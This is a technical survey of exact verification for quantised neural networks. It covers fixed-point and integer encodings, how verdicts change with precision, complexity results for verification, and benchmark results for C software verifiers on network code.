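Many networks run at much lower precision than float32, which makes their exact formulas smaller. To save memory, time and power, developers often *quantise* a trained network, converting its weights and intermediate values to small integers, typically of eight bits. Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for such networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

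Integer and fixed-point networks round more coarsely than floating-point ones, so a proof over the real numbers is less reliable for them. But their arithmetic is easier to describe exactly, because integers have no exponents to align, no infinities and no NaN.

### Integer arithmetic in a neuron

In fixed-point arithmetic with F fraction bits, the integer n stands for n/2^F. With two fraction bits, integers are in quarters, so 3 stands for 0.75. To multiply 0.75 by itself, the processor computes 3 × 3 = 9. This product is in sixteenths, so it stands for the exact answer, 0.5625. To return to quarters, the processor shifts the product two places to the right, which drops its last two bits. Binary 1001 becomes binary 10, or 2, which stands for 0.5.

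A neuron usually postpones the shift until it has added up all its products. It multiplies each integer input by an integer weight and adds the products and the bias in a wider integer, the *accumulator*. Then it shifts the sum back to the original scale and clamps it to the permitted range:

p = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

q = ⌊p / 2^F⌋,

y = min(M, max(0, q)).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, and M is the largest output the format allows. Clamping at zero implements the ReLU. When a network uses a scale that is not a power of two, the processor multiplies p by a fixed integer before shifting.

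The accumulator needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. A product of two B-bit numbers takes up to 2B bits, and Henzinger and colleagues calculate that 2B + log₂(n) + 1 bits are enough for a sum of n products. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 8-bit numbers, that is just under 27 bits, so a 32-bit accumulator cannot overflow.

This outline leaves some details open, and each of them can change the result. The table gives examples with two fraction bits.

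| Detail | Calculation | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the sum once, or round every product | Four times 0.75 × 0.75 | 36 becomes 9, or 2.25 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, or 2 |
| Store the bias in sixteenths or in quarters | 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.0625 | 15 + 1 = 16 becomes 4, or 1 | 15 becomes 3, and the bias is 0, so 0.75 |
| Round down or towards zero | −0.75 × 0.75 | −9 becomes −3, or −0.75 | −9 becomes −2, or −0.5 |

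Published models differ on these points, so an exact proof about one variant does not cover the others. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, store the bias at the finer scale and add it before the shift. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, store it at the coarser scale and add it after the shift. They also describe the rounding as towards zero, but their formula uses an arithmetic shift, which rounds negative numbers down. With a bias of 0.75, the neuron in the last row outputs 0 under rounding down and 0.25 under rounding towards zero. The C code that Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) verify in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* converts every product back to the short format before the next addition.

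The inputs also have to be converted to fixed point, and rounding them can be enough to make a property fail. Mistry and colleagues give an example with four fraction bits in which one input ranges from 2.09375 to 3 and the output must be at least 2.09375. The property holds in real arithmetic. In fixed point, the input's lower bound of 2.09375, or 33.5 sixteenths, rounds down to 33 sixteenths, which is 2.0625. The smallest output of the fixed-point network is then also 2.0625, which violates the property.

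### Order of addition and overflow

Integer addition is exact as long as every sum fits in the accumulator. It is then associative, and the order of the terms does not affect the result. The three-term neuron, which gave different floating-point results in different orders, would give the same result in every order if it used sufficiently wide integers.

The result of an overflow depends on the processor. Suppose an 8-bit accumulator, which holds −128 to 127, has to compute 100 + 100 − 100. If the accumulator *wraps around*, it subtracts 256 from any result that is too large and adds 256 to any that is too small. The first sum is then 200 − 256 = −56, and the second is −156 + 256 = 100, which is correct. Wrap-around addition is still associative, so an intermediate overflow does not affect the result if the exact final sum fits. If it does not fit, the result is badly wrong, but it is the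 same for every order of addition.

An accumulator that *saturates* replaces any result that is too large with the largest number it can hold. If that number is 127, it computes 100 + 100 − 100 as 127 − 100 = 27 from left to right, but as 100 if it subtracts first. A verifier for a network that saturates after each addition therefore has to model the order of the terms. The order does not matter if the network saturates only after the whole sum, as the clamp does.

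Sena and colleagues chose formats with enough integer bits to prevent overflow. They compared code that adds the terms one after another with code that adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The verdicts agreed in 155 of 156 comparisons, and in the other the pairwise version timed out. This fits the argument above but is not a strong test of it, because their verifier rearranges long sums before it calls the solver.

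### Encoding the shift with bits or without

In a bit-vector formula, shifting p two places to the right only drops its two lowest bits, so it needs no gates. The clamp selects q, 0 or M based on the sign and the high bits. The solver then translates the additions, multiplications and selections into clauses, as it does for floating-point significands.

Mixed-integer programming has no shift operation, but its whole-number variables can express one. With two fraction bits, q = ⌊p/4⌋ is the same as

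4q ≤ p and p ≤ 4q + 3, with q an integer.

For p = 9, the first inequality requires q to be at most 2.25 and the second requires it to be at least 1.5, so q must be 2. For p = −9, q must be −3. There is always exactly one solution, because the multiples of four divide the integers into blocks of four and every p lies in one block. Replacing p by p + 2 rounds to the nearest quarter instead. The clamp needs only 0–1 variables, like the ReLU in the real-number model.

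Both encodings are exact and permit the same counterexamples, but the integer program has no variables for individual bits. It keeps each addition as a single operation, as Vinayakumar's encoding of four-bit dot products does.

The integer program has another advantage. A solver normally starts by dropping the requirement that q be whole. What is left is

(p − 3)/4 ≤ q ≤ p/4,

which is simply a bound on the rounding error. If the property holds by a comfortable margin, this relaxed problem may be enough to prove it, and the solver never has to work out any rounded value. Otherwise it restores the requirement for one variable at a time. Splitting the network into linear pieces, as over the reals, would work badly here. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a quantised ReLU is a staircase, with a separate flat piece for every output value.

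Mistry and colleagues write the floor constraint with a constant c:

p/2^F − c ≤ q ≤ p/2^F.

They prove that this is exact if c is at least 1 − 2^(−F) and less than 1. With two fraction bits and c = 0.75, it gives the pair of inequalities above. For simplicity, they recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B) for a network with B-bit numbers. This is safe for 8-bit numbers, but for 16-bit numbers, the largest they tested, c is within 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, and their solver treats any value within 10⁻⁹ of a whole number as whole. When p/2^F is a whole number, the solver could therefore accept a q that is one too small. The version with 4q and 4q + 3 avoids this because a wrong q violates it by at least 1.

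They model overflow by saturation and consider wrap-around difficult to express in an integer program. However, one more integer variable k, which counts the wraps, is enough to express it. If p is the value before wrapping and r is the 8-bit result, the constraints are r = p − 256k and −128 ≤ r ≤ 127.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not fit either encoding directly, so Sena and colleagues replace them with lookup tables. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so 1,001 evenly spaced entries between −20 and 20, 0.04 apart, keep the error within 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The model is still exact if the deployed network uses the same table; otherwise the table is an approximation and can change the verdict. In their tests, refining the table from one decimal place to two turned one "unsafe" verdict out of 156 into "safe", and adding a third decimal place caused 66 timeouts.

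### Verdicts change with the number of bits

Giacobbe and colleagues showed in 2020 that a property can hold at one precision and fail at a higher one. When rounded to nearest, 5/16 (0.3125) becomes 1/2 with one fraction bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. The property "at least 0.3" therefore holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three. They also built a network with four hidden neurons that shows the same effect for robustness when every neuron truncates its result.

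To find out how often this happens in a trained network, they built an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. Each pixel could change by one or two brightness steps. They checked 300 test images with Reluplex, an early complete verifier for the real-number model, and with an exact bit-vector encoding. Every check finished for 244 of the images.

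| Bits | Accuracy | Safe over the reals, unsafe when quantised | Unsafe over the reals, safe when quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The third column counts false certificates. At 6 bits the figure is 25 percent, or 61 images. Most of these must be images that the network misclassifies without any change to the pixels, because it was both correct and robust on 69.7 percent of the images, only 3.7 points below its accuracy. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal those errors. From 9 bits upwards, the figure of 0.4 percent represents a single image.

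Real-number counterexamples were not entirely reliable either. Reluplex found 20 for images vulnerable in both models, and four of these did not fool the 10-bit network. A gradient-based attack, which searches numerically for violations, found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits.

Sena and colleagues checked individual properties across many more formats, using two tiny networks. One sorts irises into three species from four measurements, and the other recognises vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. One property of the iris network was safe at 6 bits, unsafe at 7, safe at 8, unsafe from 9 to 11, and safe from 12 bits upwards. A property of the vowel network was instead safe from 7 to 13 bits and unsafe at every higher precision, apart from two timeouts. Sena and colleagues suggest that such properties are close to failing anyway, since a slightly smaller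 input region makes them safe and a slightly larger one makes them unsafe. Most verdicts stopped changing by about 14 bits, but one iris property remained unsafe from 8 to 31 bits and became safe at 32.

Properties other than robustness can also depend on precision. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They put two copies of the network into one formula, gave them inputs for students who differed only in gender, and used a solver to determine how far apart the predicted scores could be. The bound was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the change.

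### Rewriting bit-vector formulas

Two formulas with the same solutions can take very different times to solve, as Giacobbe and colleagues showed by changing the order of addition. A formula that follows the processor adds the products one after another, so a sum of eight terms is a chain of seven additions. Their formula instead splits the sum in half repeatedly, which leaves only three additions between any product and the total. The result is the same because the integers do not overflow.

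For the 6-bit network, the change cut the median solving time of Boolector, Bitwuzla's predecessor, from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At 7 bits and above, the chain exceeded the 16-hour limit, while the balanced version took 1.5 hours at 7 bits and 9 hours at 10 bits. Z3, CVC4 and Yices could not handle even the 6-bit network. But a solver's rank depends on the formulas. Sena and colleagues found Yices the fastest of four solvers on their networks, in some cases 100 times as fast as Boolector.

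These times are long for a network with only 106 neurons besides its inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a more accurate convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, they proved it robust on 99 percent of the tested images, with a median time of over 3.5 hours, but every check at 7 bits or more timed out.

Henzinger and colleagues, who also proved that one version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, then made three further changes to the formula. They began with interval analysis and used its bounds on each neuron as follows:

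- If a neuron's sum can never be negative, the formula does not need the clamp at zero, and if it can never exceed M, it does not need the upper clamp. If the sum is always negative, the output is the constant 0.
- If a sum always stays between −100 and 100, it needs only 8 bits, not the 20 or more that the general formula for the accumulator would give it.

The third change does not need bounds. When weights have few bits, many are equal or are simple multiples of one another. If the formula already contains 3x, shifting 3x one place to the left gives 6x.

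Henzinger and colleagues tested the result on a 6-bit MNIST network with the same layer sizes as before, allowing pixel changes of up to four brightness steps. The balanced encoding alone solved 115 of 391 problems with CaDiCaL as Boolector's SAT solver, and 63 with an older SAT solver, Lingeling. The new encoding solved 318, and its median time on the problems it solved was 5 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for the balanced encoding with CaDiCaL. They also switched off the changes one at a time to see which was responsible for the improvement.

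| Version | Solved, of 391 | Total time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimum widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| Without simplified clamps | 88 | 83.2 hours |

Nearly all the gain comes from removing clamps. The other two changes make the formula smaller but hardly help, and without the simplified clamps they did worse than the original encoding. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two changes create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick search that Boolector tries before it expands everything into bits.

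On Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, the new encoding solved 194 of 264 problems, compared with 52 for the balanced encoding with CaDiCaL.

### Separating positive and negative weights

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Model Checking* that even the sign of the weights matters. They use quantised networks as proofs about hardware designs, for example that a chip never remains in a waiting state forever. They train a network to map each state of the chip to a number, then use a solver to prove that this number never rises and always falls when the chip is waiting. The number cannot fall forever, so the chip must eventually stop waiting. The integer version of the network is itself the proof, so there is no separate deployed network whose rounding could invalidate it.

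The networks are tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, but on 97 percent of the tasks checking the network still took longer than training it. Negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably. The remedy was to collect the positive and negative weights in separate sums and subtract once at the end. For example,

3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 5x₄ = (3x₁ + x₃) − (2x₂ + 5x₄).

The two sides are equal for all integers, and the right-hand side contains no multiplication by a negative number. *Neural Model Checking* reports that this made the checks faster.

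The way computers store negative integers probably explains much of the difference. In two's complement, the standard system, a negative number close to zero begins with a long row of ones. In a 27-bit accumulator, 3 has two ones and −3 has 26. This formula builds a product from one shifted copy of x for each 1 in the weight, so multiplying by −3 takes 13 times as many copies as multiplying by 3. An integer program avoids this problem because −3 is a coefficient in a linear constraint.

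### Integer programming against bit-vectors

In 2022, Mistry and colleagues compared the two approaches, using Gurobi to solve their own integer programs and Boolector to solve a bit-vector encoding by Baranowski and colleagues. The numbers had eight bits, including four fraction bits in every benchmark except one, which used five. The table shows how many problems each method failed to solve.

| Benchmark | Problems | Time limit | Integer program, 1 thread | Integer program, 8 threads | Bit-vectors |
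|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 1 hour | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST network from VNN-COMP | 15 | 1 hour | 3 | 0 | All, out of memory |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TwinStream (random networks) | 81 | 2 hours | 15 | 15 | 17 |
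| ACAS Xu | 180 | 1 hour | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The integer program is clearly better on the image classifiers, the largest of which have about 270,000 weights, many more than the networks in the earlier bit-vector experiments. The integer program's running time also hardly depends on precision, because Gurobi stores every number in float64 and a wider format only changes the bounds on the variables. In a bit-vector formula, each extra bit enlarges every adder. When Mistry and colleagues varied the format from 4 to 16 bits, the bit-vector solver timed out on everything above 4 bits.

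ACAS Xu is the exception. The integer program was faster on the problems it solved but left more unsolved than the bit-vector encoding did. Mistry and colleagues suspect that Gurobi got stuck in unpromising parts of the search. The eight-thread version, which ran differently configured searches in parallel, halved the number of failures. They also suggest using interval analysis to remove unnecessary ReLUs before solving. Their encoding did not yet include this step, which had helped Henzinger and colleagues most.

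The comparison with the improved bit-vector encoding is much closer. Mistry and colleagues ran their integer program on the networks of Henzinger and colleagues and solved all 800 problems, in under 6 seconds on average. For the bit-vector encoding, they list 82 timeouts on MNIST and 206 on Fashion-MNIST. They appear to have assumed 400 problems in each set, but Henzinger and colleagues report on only 391 and 264, of which 73 and 70 were unsolved. Median times were similar, at 4 to 5 seconds for the bit-vector encoding and just over 5 seconds for the integer program, though on different computers. Neither method therefore has an advantage on a typical problem, but the integer program is better on hard ones.

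Sena and colleagues also checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 32-bit numbers, and proved it every time. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that works with the real-number model, timed out on 13. However, preventing overflow took 28 bits for the integer part, which left only four for the fraction. Every weight was therefore a multiple of 1/16, so the two tools were solving slightly different problems.

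### Networks with one-bit weights

In a *binarised* network, each weight and activation is either +1 or −1, so a single bit can represent it. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. We can therefore compute the output of a neuron without a bias by counting the inputs that equal their weights. The output is +1 if at least half of them do.

A neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs +1 exactly when at least two of "a", "not b" and "c" are true, where the Boolean variables a, b and c are true when the corresponding input is +1. This is the carry rule of a full adder, so it takes six clauses. The encoding needs no rounding, shifting or clamping, and the whole network becomes a moderately sized formula for an ordinary SAT solver. Neurons with more inputs need counting circuits, and neurons that share several inputs and weights can share parts of these circuits.

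Binarised networks are naturally modelled in bits, because splitting their numbers into bits does not make the formula any larger. Henzinger and colleagues say this approach can handle networks of decent size, but that binarised networks are not very common in practice.

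## Does exact finite-precision arithmetic make verification harder in theory?

Tools that model rounding exactly handle much smaller networks than tools that model arithmetic over the real numbers. Either their encodings and solvers could be improved, or the problem itself is harder. The second possibility is a question for complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description.

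The decision problem is to determine whether a given network maps any input in a set of allowed inputs to an output in a set of bad outputs. In the standard version, linear inequalities describe both sets.

Three complexity classes matter here, with polynomial and exponential bounds measured in the length of the problem's description. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME is defined like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and checks. Each class contains the one before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

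Proving safety means showing that no bad input exists, which is the complement of the decision problem. When the decision problem is NP-complete, proving safety is therefore complete for coNP, the class of complements of NP problems. A counterexample is a short certificate that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of an equally short certificate of safety that works for every network. PSPACE is closed under complement, so proving safety is PSPACE-complete whenever the decision problem is.

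### Rational networks: guess the active neurons

The obvious certificate that a network is unsafe is an input that violates the safety property. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, used this certificate to argue that verification is in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in the argument, because it does not rule out that every such input has too many digits to write down in polynomial time.

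They instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves a single linear program, like one row of the case table for the two-neuron network, and the checker can solve it in polynomial time. This also repairs the original argument, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with polynomially many digits.

To prove NP-hardness, one turns a Boolean formula into a network that has a bad input exactly when the formula can be true. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

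1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The outputs count as bad if all the clauses equal 1. Fractional inputs could cheat, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends, and the output condition requires it to be zero. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

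### Stored networks: guess the input

For a network already stored in a fixed format, a counterexample input can serve as the certificate that a property fails. Each input value has as many bits as a stored weight, so the input is short compared with the network's description. The checker runs the network on this input and tests whether the output violates the property. This works for any rounding rule, overflow behaviour or order of addition that the checker can reproduce, and it needs no linear programming.

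The problem also remains NP-hard. Alsmann and colleagues observe that the translation from Boolean formulas uses only simple constants and sums no larger than the number of clauses, n, so about log₂ n integer bits are enough to compute everything exactly. For linear specifications, verification is therefore NP-complete in both settings.

Individual families of networks can still become harder or easier. Take a network with no ReLUs, four inputs between 0 and 1, and the output

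5x₁ + 8x₂ + 13x₃ + 21x₄.

Over the reals, checking whether the output can be 20 is a linear program, and the answer is yes, for example with x₄ = 20/21 and the other inputs at zero. In an integer format, every input is 0 or 1, and no selection of the four weights adds up to 20. For weights of any length, deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Over the reals, verification takes polynomial time whenever the number of ReLUs is bounded.

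Finite precision can make verification easier when a network has a single input. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the real-number problem is NP-complete even with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per hidden layer. It takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the cases of two and three are open. Their proof encodes a list of Boolean values in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, but a float32 significand has room for only twelve such digits. There are about 1.07 billion float32 values from 0 to 1, so a program can verify the network by running it on all of them.

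### The PSPACE-hardness result

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for *bit-level specifications*. These can apply bitwise "and", "or" and "not" to words, and test whether two words are equal.

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which put "for every" or "there is" in front of each variable. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The reduction encodes each variable as a word that lists its values in all cases side by side. For the statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a", the cases are a = 0 and a = 1, so the word A = 01 lists the values of a, and the word B lists the b chosen in each case. The specification requires A and B to differ in every position, and B = 10 satisfies it. If "there is a b" came first, b could not depend on a, so B would have to be 00 or 11, and neither differs from 01 in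 both positions.

With k "for every" variables there are 2ᵏ cases, so each number in the network needs 2ᵏ bits. For k = 40, a single number would fill about 137 gigabytes. The problem's description stays short because it contains only the width, the 13-digit number 1,099,511,627,776.

The specification cannot spell out such long words, so the network has to build them by shifting and adding. With eight bits, it can produce the alternating pattern from a word of ones:

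- Shift 11111111 right by one place and by two places, and subtract: 01111111 − 00111111 = 01000000.
- Add a copy shifted by two places: 01000000 + 00010000 = 01010000.
- Add a copy shifted by four places: 01010000 + 00000101 = 01010101.

Each copy doubles the finished part, so the number of steps grows only with k.

People understandably took this result to show that quantisation makes verification harder, since verification over the reals is in NP, and so is the problem of satisfying a bit-level specification alone. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty comes from the quantised network and partly explains why exact tools lag behind. They also noted that their specifications can express more than users normally need.

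### What causes the jump

Alsmann and colleagues describe a "widespread misunderstanding" of this result and separate the factors behind it. These include the specification language, which can be linear or bit-level, and how the problem states the number format. If the network is stored in that format, its description is at least as long as one of its numbers. If the problem instead gives a network with rational weights and an instruction such as "run this with 1000-bit numbers", the width takes only four digits to write.

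| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational | NP-complete | – |
| Network stored in its format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width supplied as a number, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width supplied as a number, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width supplied as a number, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

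Alsmann and colleagues' results show that the jump requires both factors, although in their introduction they attribute it to the specification language alone. When the network is already stored in its format, the problem stays in NP even with bit-level specifications. The guess-and-run argument still works in that case, because checking a bit-level condition on a given input and output is fast.

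The argument for the linear column is less thorough when the width is given as a number in the problem. The proof relies on linear programs having short solutions, but it does not work through how rounding affects them.

Supplying the width as a number makes sense when someone imports a network and then chooses a format. However, the hardness proof needs widths that grow exponentially, and a 64-bit word can hold only six "for every" variables. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, defend measuring the problem's size by the width itself, because a computer has to store every bit of these numbers.

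They still get PSPACE-completeness, even with linear specifications, because their networks take graphs as inputs. Such a model might be used to detect bots in a social network of any size, and a counterexample can be a graph with exponentially many nodes. Each number is short, but the whole graph may be too long to serve as an NP certificate.

### Reading numbers bit by bit

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification is in PSPACE for fixed-point formats with very long numbers. Their proof uses a finite automaton, a machine with limited memory that reads symbols one at a time. The automaton reads all inputs and outputs in parallel, starting from the last bit, and checks the arithmetic as it goes.

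Suppose it has to check that y = 3x for x = 0110, or 6. At each position it multiplies the bit of x by 3, adds the carry, compares the last bit of the result with the corresponding bit of y, and keeps the rest as the new carry. The carries are 0, 1, 2 and 1, and the output is 10010, or 18. The carry never exceeds 2, however long x is.

For a whole network, the automaton stores one carry for each linear operation, a position counter and the activation pattern. It also guesses at the start how each sum will round and checks the guess against the digits that the format drops. It can check a bit-level specification at the same time, since "and", "or" and "not" involve only the current position. The automaton has exponentially many possible states, but each has a short description, so searching for an accepting run takes only polynomial memory.

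Floating-point addition breaks this scheme because it has to align the exponents first. In 1.25 + 0.375, for example, the shift is two places, so an automaton that reads both significands from the last bit has to store each bit of 1.25 for two steps before adding it to the matching bit of 0.375. If the exponent width is constant, so is the largest possible shift, and the state stays small. If the exponent width can vary, the automaton may have to store exponentially many bits. The known upper bound is then NEXPTIME, which allows enough time to write out the entire input and run the network. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm exists or the problem is that hard.

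An older result suggests that the difficulty depends on the distance between interacting bits. *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding* (Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, 2013) studies formulas in which word widths are written in binary.

| Operations allowed besides "and", "or", "not" and equality | Which bits can interact | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
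| None | Only bits in the same position | NP-complete |
| Shift by one place | Neighbouring bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Shift by any constant | Bits at any distance | NEXPTIME-complete |

Addition does not raise the complexity in the second row, because a carry moves only to the neighbouring bit. Floating-point alignment looks more like the third row, which makes NEXPTIME-hardness plausible but does not prove it.

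The problem that Henzinger and colleagues originally proved PSPACE-hard appears to be NEXPTIME-complete, which would close the gap they left between PSPACE and NEXPTIME. Their networks specify shift distances as binary numbers, so they can shift a word by any constant, and the specification supplies the remaining operations in the third row of the table. This does not contradict the PSPACE-completeness result for fixed-point formats, because there every weight is written out in full and can shift a number only by about as many places as the weight has digits.

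### Same class, different formulas

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. The theorems do not quite support this. Both problems are in the same complexity class, but translating one NP-complete problem into another can still make it much larger, even though the growth is polynomial. For a layer of 50 neurons with 50 inputs each, the real-number model needs 50 yes-or-no choices and a set of linear constraints, while the float32 circuits estimated earlier need about 17 million clauses.

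Formula size does not determine solving time either. Fröhlich and colleagues give the example of checking x + y = y + x for million-bit words. The query is four lines long, but bit-blasting turns it into a huge circuit. A solver that first puts the terms of every sum into a standard order can settle it without building the circuit.

The same applies to quantised networks, where Henzinger and colleagues greatly sped up their solver by simplifying its formulas. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar improvement with integer programming. Its tool, EQV, exactly models the rounding scheme of the machine-learning library PyTorch. EQV first searches for a counterexample numerically, then tries to prove safety with bounds, and leaves only the remaining cases to the integer program, which it simplifies using those bounds. It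 was up to 100 times as fast as the integer program alone and handled networks more than twice as large as earlier exact methods could.

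## How well do bit-precise tools work on neural network code?

Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC model floating-point arithmetic exactly when they check C programs, and developers have used CBMC on code as large as the Linux kernel. These tools can treat a neural network translated into C like any other program. In the most thorough test so far, Manino and colleagues found that the tools can check small single layers but rarely whole networks, and that half of the tools gave some wrong answers.

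### From a trained network to a C program

Converters such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a trained network into plain C, with the weights as constant arrays and the layers as nested loops. Developers use them to run small networks on microcontrollers, so the program they verify can be the one they deploy. Unlike an ONNX file, the C source specifies the order of the additions.

The user then writes a short main program, called a *harness*, to express the property. The harness creates an input that can take any float32 value, restricts it to the permitted set, runs the network, and calls an error function if the output is unsafe. The verifier has to determine whether any input leads to that call. This simplified harness checks that a ReLU returns zero for every input that is not positive:

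```
float x = any_float();
assume(x <= 0);
float y = x;
if (x < 0) y = 0;
if (y != 0) error();
```

### Unroll, rename, solve

CBMC and ESBMC use *bounded model checking*. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes how this works in CBMC. CBMC first replaces each loop with copies of its body, up to a chosen number. For example, the loop for a neuron with three inputs becomes three multiplications and three additions in a row.

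The tool then gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns a value to it, which turns every assignment into an equation. The harness becomes

x ≤ 0, y₁ = x, y₂ = (0 if x < 0, otherwise y₁).

Finally, the tool adds the condition for reaching the error, y₂ ≠ 0, and passes the formula to a SAT or SMT solver. The formula has no solution, because y₂ is zero whenever x is negative or zero, and NaN does not satisfy the assumption x ≤ 0.

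The lack of a solution proves the program safe only if the tool has unrolled every loop completely. Otherwise, a longer run might still reach the error, so the correct verdict is "unknown" (*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0*, 2024).

Neural networks suit this method in one respect, because the size of a layer fixes how many times its loops run. But complete unrolling can produce very large formulas. *Kani* (2026), which describes a Rust verifier built on CBMC, gives the example of Euclid's algorithm on 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, yet the unrolled formula is too large for solvers in practice. Unrolling a network layer takes one copy of its inner loop's body for every weight, though the operations differ from those in Euclid's algorithm.

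### A benchmark with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well the tools work. It contains 912 C programs with one property each, of which 450 are safe and 462 are unsafe. It extends a first version with 607 properties. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that the tools had trouble with mathematical functions and larger networks in that version.

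The programs range from single functions to whole networks. Manino and colleagues needed to know the right answer for each without relying on the tools under test, and they used three methods:

- For mathematical functions, activation functions and networks with a single input, they tried every relevant float32 value. The single-input networks approximate a polynomial. After finding each network's largest error, they wrote three properties that allow slightly more error and three that allow less.
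- For other programs, they constructed the answer along with the problem. Some networks encode Boolean formulas, for instance. To obtain a formula with no solution, they started from the contradiction "a and not a" and repeatedly replaced a clause C with the two clauses "C or b" and "C or not b".
- For networks from VNN-COMP, they used the counterexamples that had survived the replay in C and accepted the competition's "safe" verdicts.

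Some of the benchmark's constructed answers depend on real-number arguments. For the Hopfield networks, which repair flipped signs in a stored pattern, Manino and colleagues bounded the outputs by testing only the two most extreme inputs. This is enough if the outputs never decrease as the inputs grow, but half of these networks use SoftSign, which can decrease slightly in float32. Another group of networks has a Lipschitz constant that is known only for real arithmetic. These answers are therefore reliable only where the property leaves some room for rounding error.

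### Results for eight tools

Manino and colleagues ran the 2024 versions of eight tools from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, with the settings their developers had chosen for that competition. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. Everyone on the team also works on ESBMC, but they did not change it for the test.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
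|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool gave a correct verdict for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but 121 of its 426 "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

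PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts are the most serious errors for safety, because they certify unsafe programs as safe. All 66 of CBMC's "safe" verdicts were correct. A wrong "unsafe" verdict wastes time but is often easy to detect. CBMC prints a trace with the input and intermediate values, so the user can run the program on that input and see whether the error occurs. Pinaka does not print a trace.

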